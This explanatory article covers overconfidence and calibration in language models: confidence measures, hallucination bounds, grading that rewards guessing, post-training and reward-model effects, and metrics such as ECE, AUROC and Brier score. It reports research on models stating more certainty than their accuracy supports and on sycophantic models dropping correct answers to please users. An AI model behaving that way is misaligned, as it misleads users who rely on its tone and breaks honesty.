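# Overconfidence in language models, and why tests of calibrated self-doubt stop measuring improvement near their ceiling

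## What it means for a language model to be overconfident

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. A language model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. For example, its stated confidence might average 90% over a set of questions when only 70% of its answers are correct. Psychologists measured the same gap in people decades before anyone looked for it in software.

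Overconfidence matters in practice because readers use the tone of an answer to decide whether to check it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on about 65% of the strongly worded openings, and less often on hedged ones. Tone is probably not the main influence for everyone. In *The Decision to Verify*, a study of 199 people, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that prior trust in chatbots had the most influence on who checked, though their experiment varied the chatbot's warmth but not its hedging.

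### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" might be "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33 or "your" with 0.15. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

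A language model answers questions using the same loop. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a likely token is "Charles", and after "Charles" a likely one is "Darwin", because the model was trained on many questions followed by their answers. An answer produced this way can differ each time the question is asked, and no step of the loop checks it against the facts.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, using the tokens before it, and developers adjust its internal numbers when it predicts wrongly. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. In an example from early work on GPT that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model responded with a similar request about the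 theory of gravity. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses where a person or another model has chosen the better one, and then on problems, such as mathematical ones, where a program can check the result and reward a correct one. Each of these steps changes the probabilities, including the probability that a reply will contain "certainly" or "I'm not sure".

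### Where researchers look for confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts existing methods for measuring a model's confidence into three groups. The first uses the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. The second asks the same question many times and checks how far the answers agree. The third uses stated confidence, meaning what the model writes about its own certainty, either as a percentage or in words such as "probably".

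*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives simple formulas for the first two. If an answer has *m* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, its token confidence is their geometric mean, (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*), which keeps a long answer from scoring low just because it is long. If the most frequent of *n* repeated answers appears *f* times, agreement is *f*/*n*. Agreement is informative only when the temperature is above zero. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so every run returns the same answer and agreement is 100% on every question.

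Take an invented question: in what year did the lighthouse at Carrow Head get its first electric lamp? The model writes a few lines of reasoning, mentions a rewiring in 1931, and finishes with "1931. I'm 90% sure." Suppose the year consists of two tokens, "193" and "1", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97. Token confidence is then about 98%. Over twenty runs, however, the model gives 1931 eleven times, 1928 six times and 1934 three times, so agreement is 55%. Stated confidence is 90%. (The true year, in this story, is 1928.)

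The three numbers can differ without any malfunction. Token confidence is high because the reasoning has already named 1931 and the final answer only repeats it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that naming the answer in the reasoning biases the probabilities of the final choice. Agreement is lower because each run reasons from scratch and may arrive at a different year. The 90% is also generated text, and the loop does not compute it from either of the other numbers.

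Token probabilities can make the same answers look underconfident or overconfident, depending on the text that precedes them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside a model) and measured the token probabilities of those same answers after two different prompts. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Across twenty combinations of model and question set, the score was below accuracy in eighteen after the bare question and above accuracy in all twenty after the original prompt. A claim that a model is overconfident should therefore name the source of the confidence. For most purposes, stated confidence matters most because it is what the user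 sees.

### Overconfidence as a property of a set

Michael and colleagues borrow their definition from psychology. For a set of questions *Q*, let conf(*Q*) be the average confidence the model gives its chosen answers and acc(*Q*) the share of those answers that are right. Then

overconfidence(*Q*) = conf(*Q*) − acc(*Q*).

A model's overconfidence is its average stated confidence minus its accuracy, so a negative result means underconfidence. The eleven models tested, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

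Overconfidence can only be measured over many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong, which makes its accuracy 100% or 0%. For one answer given at 80% confidence, the formula gives either 20 points of underconfidence or 80 points of overconfidence, even if 80% was the right confidence to give. An average over many answers can still hide errors, since overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Calibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy at each level of confidence.

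Researchers use the term more loosely than this. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of medical questions, describes overconfidence in the same sentence as giving high confidence to incorrect predictions and as confidence that exceeds accuracy. These differ, because a model that gives 95% confidence to every answer and gets one in twenty wrong has given high confidence to some incorrect answers, but its confidence matches its accuracy. Rathi and colleagues measure the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, which was about 15% for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Their measure is compatible with the formula because they counted as strong only phrases that convey absolute or near-absolute certainty. If "definitely" means about 100% confidence, a 15% error rate is a gap of about 15 points between confidence and accuracy.

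Psychologists also divide human overconfidence into overestimation (thinking you are better than you are), overprecision (being too certain that you know the truth) and overplacement (an exaggerated belief that you are better than others). As Michael and colleagues acknowledge, asking how sure a model is of one answer cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too certain of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is correct. Measuring overplacement would require a different question.

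### Error, hallucination, lying and flattery

Overconfidence is a model's stated confidence minus its accuracy. A model that gives 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time is therefore not overconfident, even though it gets most questions wrong. Most people would still prefer a model that claims certainty and is right 97% of the time, although that model is overconfident by 3 percentage points.

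A hallucination is a single false statement presented as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error. As an example, in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose a narrower definition that counts only confident errors and treats an appropriately hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

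Hallucination and overconfidence can each occur without the other. Suppose a model gives a thousand answers at 99% confidence and gets ten wrong. It has hallucinated ten times, but its confidence exactly matches its accuracy. A model that says "about 70% likely" each time and is right on 40% of its answers is overconfident by 30 percentage points, though it has presented nothing as established fact.

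*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses a definition of lying that requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and intend the listener to accept it as true. The test therefore measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. An overconfident model can do perfectly well on honesty if it states the same wrong year however one asks. The lighthouse model is a harder case because it wrote "90% sure" while its own answers agreed only 55% of the time. That sentence misdescribes the model, but calling it a lie would require showing that the model had some access to the lower figure and gave the higher one in order to mislead. A mismatch between the two measurements doesn't establish either of these.

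Sycophancy means agreeing with users in order to please them. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the typical symptom is a model that drops a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Whether it does so depends on how strongly the suggestion influences it and how firmly it held the answer, so giving way may well be a sign of weakly held answers. A model can also be sycophantic without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in selecting evidence, where the model supplies valid examples that fit the user's hunch and leaves out those that would contradict it. In an experiment where people had to discover a hidden rule, this bias made them less likely to find it and more sure of themselves, so the excess confidence was in the person rather than the model.

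### Four test cases

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, replies "14 March" without qualification, and happens to be right. This one answer is not enough to tell whether the model is overconfident, and being right by luck does not rule it out. If the model guesses just as confidently for 365 strangers, it will be right about once, and its confidence will exceed its accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points across the whole set, including the lucky answer.

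A model that hedges every answer can still be overconfident. If it attaches "60% sure" to every answer, it is overconfident when 30% of its answers are right, underconfident when 90% are, and neither when 60% are. Yona and colleagues use the last case to show how little such a hedge is worth, since it doesn't help the reader tell the good answers from the bad. When the hedge is only a "maybe", there is no number to compare with the model's accuracy. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies of this sort because they had not decided beforehand how to score them.

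The third model says "definitely", but when it is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers agree only 55% of the time. This shows that the model is overconfident, even if we don't know the correct answer. The question has only one correct answer, so at most 55% of the repeated answers can be correct. If the model says "definitely" every time, and the word means close to 100%, its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy on those answers by at least about 45 percentage points.

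The same reasoning applies to a result in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). There, models gave their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options, and when the options appeared as the model's own answers the four figures added up to between roughly 198% and 315%. One option in four is right, so the average should have been 25%, and it was somewhere between 50% and 79%. (When the options appeared to come from the user, the totals were lower, at roughly 135% to 243%, and still too high.)

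Yona and colleagues would call the "definitely" model unfaithful because its words do not match how settled its answers are. Unlike overconfidence, faithfulness can be assessed for a single answer by rerunning the question. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a faithfulness score that is 0.5 when wording is unrelated to agreement among the repeated answers and 1 when the two match perfectly. The model could still have been overconfident even if its answers had agreed perfectly. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that repeating a prompt measures self-confidence, and that a model can return the same wrong answer every time.

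The last of the four cases is the model that is 99% sure and wrong once. This error is almost no evidence of overconfidence, though people tend to find it the most damning of the four. A model whose 99% confidence is exactly right will still be wrong about once in a hundred answers. Over a hundred independent questions, its probability of making at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove. Five or more errors in the hundred would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated model would do that badly in only about one in 290 such tests.

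## Why training produces confident answers to uncertain questions

A model can state an answer as fact even when it has poor grounds for it. The loop that produces text causes part of this, and training causes the rest.

### Sampling hides the probability

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a minor politician. The model gives 14 March a probability of 40%, and the other dates share the remaining 60%. The software draws one date according to these probabilities. If it draws 14 March, the reply is "Her birthday is 14 March." The reply would sound just as certain if the chosen date had a probability of 2% or 99%, because nothing in this process copies the probability into the text.

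Obituaries and reference books seldom hedge a date of birth, so a model that imitates them will seldom hedge one either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. A reader could not have relied on the absence of a hedge, since 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. Some questions in the test left out whom or what they were about, as if someone had asked when the bridge opened without saying which bridge. Of 471 answers to such questions, only 27 stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

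Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, without writing out any reasoning first, and found this even in models with a billion parameters or fewer. Confidence here means the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning. If a base model gives 14 March in 40% of runs, answers it gives with that level of confidence should be right about 40% of the time. That percentage would be useful to a reader, but a single answer doesn't show it.

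### Why pretraining leads to errors

Sampling explains why a guess reads like a fact, but not why the model guesses instead of writing "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offered a statistical explanation in a September 2025 preprint. They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

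Their argument compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set *E* of errors. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training text, which the argument assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test. Count it as accepting a text if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as rejecting the text otherwise. Then

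error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that falls in *E*. The misclassification rate is the share of test items on which the model accepts an error or rejects a valid text. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more errors than valid texts. *δ* is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of texts it accepts and the share of the training text made up of those same texts.

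The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test, in which each possible error accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of the items. The model accepts an error only when it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates each error it accepts more than twice as often as that error appears in the test.

Rejected valid texts lead to errors less directly. Suppose they make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. If *δ* is zero, texts the model rejects also make up 30% of its output. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts can fill only a little of that 30% and the rest must be errors.

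If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model might always name a date, choosing each of 365 dates with equal probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. It therefore gets every valid item wrong, and valid items make up half the test. With two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know") and *δ* at zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

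### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can give one reliably only if the training text contained it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing from the singleton rate, *s*. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, *N*. For arbitrary facts of this kind they prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

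error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large body of text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of new statements from the same source will be about people whose birthday has not appeared at all. A model can memorise a date it has seen once, so its errors come from the dates it has never seen, and the share of statements about birthdays that appear only once gives a rough estimate of how many of those to expect.

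In the paper's example, a singleton rate of 20% means that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This figure is rounded and assumes a very large *N*. With 100 million birthday statements, the term in *N* lowers the bound by about 1.5 percentage points and 2/364 lowers it by another half a point, leaving 18% if *δ* is zero. With a million statements, the term in *N* alone is nearly 12 points, and the bound falls below 8%. The theorem also implies that some calibrated training method achieves an error rate of about *s*, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts. For the capitals of countries, which the training text repeats many times, *s* is about zero and the bound places no limit on accuracy.

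Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. They also tested the role of *δ* by deliberately making a model less calibrated. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved hallucination in some cases. These training sets had only about 5,000 examples, so the results support the form of the bound but don't show how large the effect is in a commercial model.

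The theorem on singletons assumes that facts are independent of one another, that each has only one wording, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors where it fails. A bigger difficulty is that the theorem doesn't seem to explain why models are known for inventing references to books and articles. Most publications get several mentions online, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors instead to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. They explain miscounted letters in a similar way. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out while reasoning,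 counted correctly.

### Why a model that may abstain escapes the bound

A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows for this because *δ* is close to 1 when the model always abstains and the training text nearly always gives a date. But pretraining adjusts a model to fit the training text. If the texts a model accepts are rarer in its output than in the training text, scaling up their probabilities improves the fit. Pretraining therefore pushes *δ* towards zero, where the bound no longer allows the model to avoid errors.

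Kalai and colleagues describe *δ* as a weak form of calibration, and conclude that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. *δ* compares a model's output with its training text, while calibration in the usual sense compares confidence with accuracy, so their conclusion is not an argument for overconfidence. A model that declines every birthday question and gives accurate percentages on the rest would have a large *δ* without being overconfident.

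Others have argued that hallucination is unavoidable whatever the training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Their example is a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. I think the two sides are mostly using different definitions. If any mismatch with the true answer counts as a hallucination, then so does "I don't know", and no model can avoid hallucinating. Overconfidence is a narrower problem that a model can avoid by abstaining.

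### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain wherever it would probably be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a blank. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

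while abstaining earns 0. Guessing is better at any probability above zero. A model that guessed the birthdays of 10,000 strangers at random would gain about 27 points and produce more than 9,900 false statements, and it would still outscore a model that admitted ignorance every time.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess because wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower score under ordinary instructions had come from abstaining.

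To see how common such grading is, the researchers examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points and a fair one with factual errors 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know". The ten were selected from prominent tests in mid-2025 and are not a random sample of all tests.

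Test scores affect models because developers use them to choose data, architectures and training methods. The same arithmetic applies in post-training when a program rewards correct solutions and gives nothing for any other response. In a February 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer who judged models by accuracy would reject a useful safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores and may be off by a point.

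| Model | Right, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but all four models lost accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the safeguard out. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from grading, since that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules.

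Changing the grading may not be enough. When the researchers stated in the question that an error would lose 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. But the proposal concerns what developers select for over years. These models were developed in a field that graded on accuracy, so their poor response to a new instruction is weak evidence about what new incentives would produce. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model that abstains well under stated penalties might still misjudge when to abstain in an ordinary conversation.

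### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included early evidence that training can harm calibration, in two plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, measured the same change in six newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to each base model and to its post-trained version, which they tested both with and without the chat format (the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's). They then computed expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers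 with similar confidence. This error averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 after post-training and 0.22 with the chat format added. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points over the same steps. The increase in calibration error ranged from 0.05 in the largest Llama model to 0.36 in the smallest Gemma.

The steps of post-training don't seem to harm calibration equally. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one further trained to imitate sample responses, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Imitation uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, and a model does best on that objective by matching the true frequencies. DPO rewards a model for favouring the better response in each pair, and nothing in its objective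 keeps the model's probabilities in line with its accuracy. The comparison covers only one family of small models. The damage is reversible, though. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) cut one DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024 with further training aimed at calibration.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

Many developers also train a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and then train the assistant to score highly with it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models rate a response higher just for expressing confidence. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of each response and a low one (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, even when the response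 was labelled as worse in the original data.

The effect on the finished assistant was less clear. On one set of common-sense questions, models that had gone through preference training gave mostly high confidence scores, while the models they were trained from used a wider range of scores. But calibration error did not reliably rise. In the paper's Llama 3 8B results, ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model lowered calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy improved. For Mistral-7B answering directly, the error rose on five of six question sets, each time by less than two percentage points. The bias in reward models is well supported for the models tested, but these results don't show that it explains most of the miscalibration after post-training.

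Reward models may also give confident answers higher scores because people prefer them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. If customers share it, a developer whose model hedges may lose them to a competitor.

Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. Llama 3 8B trained with this reward model had a lower calibration error on all six question sets when answering directly, and did about as well as before on two tests of general chat quality (8.05 against 8.00 on MT-Bench, and 14.1 against 14.6 on Arena-Hard). However, the prompt asked the model to give its confidence as a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept more hedging in ordinary conversation.

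### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

In the four-option experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models' confidence added up to far more than 100%, and the totals were higher when the options appeared as the model's own answers. On average, models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in a multiple-choice option when it appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy would have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

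The gap also appeared in mathematics problems and open-ended questions, and in GPT-5.2, where it ranged from 8 to 22 points. When the researchers asked for a percentage on the multiple-choice questions, the gap was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model but under 2 for the larger Llama.

The researchers suggest that a model trusts an answer more because it produced that answer. In the four-option experiment, though, the researchers had supplied the answers, so an answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise confidence. Some prompts also used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the gap. Moving an answer into the user's turn before asking about it reduces the overconfidence without retraining, but doesn't show which step of post-training creates the bias.

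### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Post-training does teach models to abstain some of the time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An internal signal, on by default, leads the model to say that it lacks the information to answer. When a question concerns a well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses the default signal and the model answers. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default signal stays on and the model declines.

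The researchers tested this by artificially activating the "known answer" signal or suppressing the "can't answer" one. In both cases, Claude stated quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The same thing can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Recognising the name switches off the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer.

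A minor politician may appear in the training text hundreds of times, in reports of votes and speeches, while her date of birth appears once or never. Her name is familiar enough to suppress "I don't know", but the model is still guessing the date. Better incentives would help only if training also gave the model a signal that depends on the particular fact and not just on the name.

The default refusal can also stop a model from giving an answer it has. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model failed to simplify the square root of 27 when told that it was a preschool student, though it could do so without that instruction. Playing a child had strengthened the "I don't know" signal.

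Evidence for the mechanism is still limited. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Findings from a second model offer some support. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding signals in a small Google model and confirmed their effect by intervening on them, though only in English.

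## How stated confidence is scored

A researcher scores stated confidence by asking a model questions with known answers, getting a percentage for each answer, and comparing the percentages with whether the answers were right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply what this calculation needs, but they found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

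### Getting the percentage and grading the answer

A model can give its percentage before, with or after its answer. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence given before any reasoning estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence given afterwards estimates whether the answer it has just produced is right. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the early prompt tells the model to think briefly, without solving the problem, about how many steps it would take and how it might fail, and then to output only a percentage. The researchers then pose the problem again to get the answer. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked for the answer and the percentage in one reply. Michael and colleagues supplied the answers themselves for one of their question sets, half of them deliberately false, and asked only how likely each was to be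 correct.

Models use few of the values on a percentage scale when they state their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure of how fully confidence reflects the available information about which answers are right, where 1 is ideal.

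Measured overconfidence also depends on how answers are graded. Chhikara had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers, and found that smaller models often marked them wrongly. Kim and Kang compared a lenient rule, which accepts an answer that contains the reference answer or forms part of it, with a strict rule that requires an exact match. The strict rule lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across fifteen combinations of model and question set. The models' stated confidence was the same under both rules, so their measured overconfidence rose by the same amount.

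### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

- Model A says 90% every time.
- Model B says 70% every time.
- Model C says 90% on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. It says 40% on the other 40 and gets 16 right.

B and C are perfectly calibrated, because the share of their answers that are right at each confidence level matches that level. Only C discriminates, meaning it tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Someone who double-checks C's 40 low-confidence answers will find 24 of its 30 errors. B's user knows that about three answers in ten are wrong, but can't tell from B's stated confidence which ones to doubt.

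A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. Suppose model D gives the same answers as C, but states 99% confidence where C states 90%, and 95% where C states 40%. D separates right answers from wrong ones as well as C does but is badly overconfident. D's fault is easier to fix than B's. A developer who has measured D's accuracy can replace 99% with 90% and 95% with 40%, which turns D into C. This kind of conversion would not help B, because B states the same confidence for every answer.

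AUROC measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. If *r* is the confidence of the right answer and *w* that of the wrong one,

AUROC = P(*r* > *w*) + ½ P(*r* = *w*).

C has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the two are equal in 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708. Ties count half, so C's AUROC is (1,296 + 354)/2,100, or about 0.79. D's is the same because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. A and B tie on every pair and score 0.5, the level expected by chance.

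### Expected calibration error and its faults

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, measures calibration alone. Researchers often use ten groups that each cover 10 percentage points of confidence. They ignore the sign of each gap and give larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|,

where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* the total. A's answers all fall in one group, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. B and C both score 0. A model that said 50% every time and got 70 right would also score 0.20, although it is underconfident. This is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately.

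B's perfect score shows the most obvious weakness of ECE. Any model could earn that score by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists this among seven faults of ECE, several of which come from the grouping.

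Errors can cancel within a group. Suppose another model has 65% confidence in its answers to 50 questions and gets 40 right, then has 75% confidence on another 50 and gets 30 right. It is underconfident by 15 points on the first half and overconfident by 15 on the second. With five groups, each 20 points wide, all its answers fall in the group from 60% to 80%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is 0. With ten groups, the two halves fall into different groups, and the same answers give an ECE of 0.15.

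Narrower groups reduce cancellation but make chance errors worse, because each group holds fewer answers. Suppose B has exactly a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. Its accuracy will typically miss 70% by three or four points in either direction. ECE measures only the size of each miss, so these misses don't average out over repeated tests, and B's ECE averages about 0.04 when it should be 0. A perfectly calibrated model that spread 100 answers evenly over ten groups would average about 0.10, because each group would hold only ten answers.

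Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found this upward bias when they simulated a million tests of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 answers sorted into 15 groups. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so small tests can hide the advantage of a good model over a mediocre one. Groups with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results than groups covering equal ranges of confidence. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating the bias and subtracting it. This correction matters most when there are many groups or few answers.

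How much the grouping matters depends on the size of the test. Kim and Kang tried several ways of estimating calibration error on tests with roughly 700 to 1,200 answers each. The choice of method changed their comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities by at most 0.027, while the choice of preceding prompt changed it by 0.287.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no groups. For each answer, take the difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Square the differences and average them:

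Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

A lower Brier score is better. Each of A's right answers scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so A's average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. B averages 0.21 and C averages 0.15. Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes B from C.

The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, defines this as a rule under which the true probabilities, and no others, give the best expected score. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. The expected penalty is

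*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

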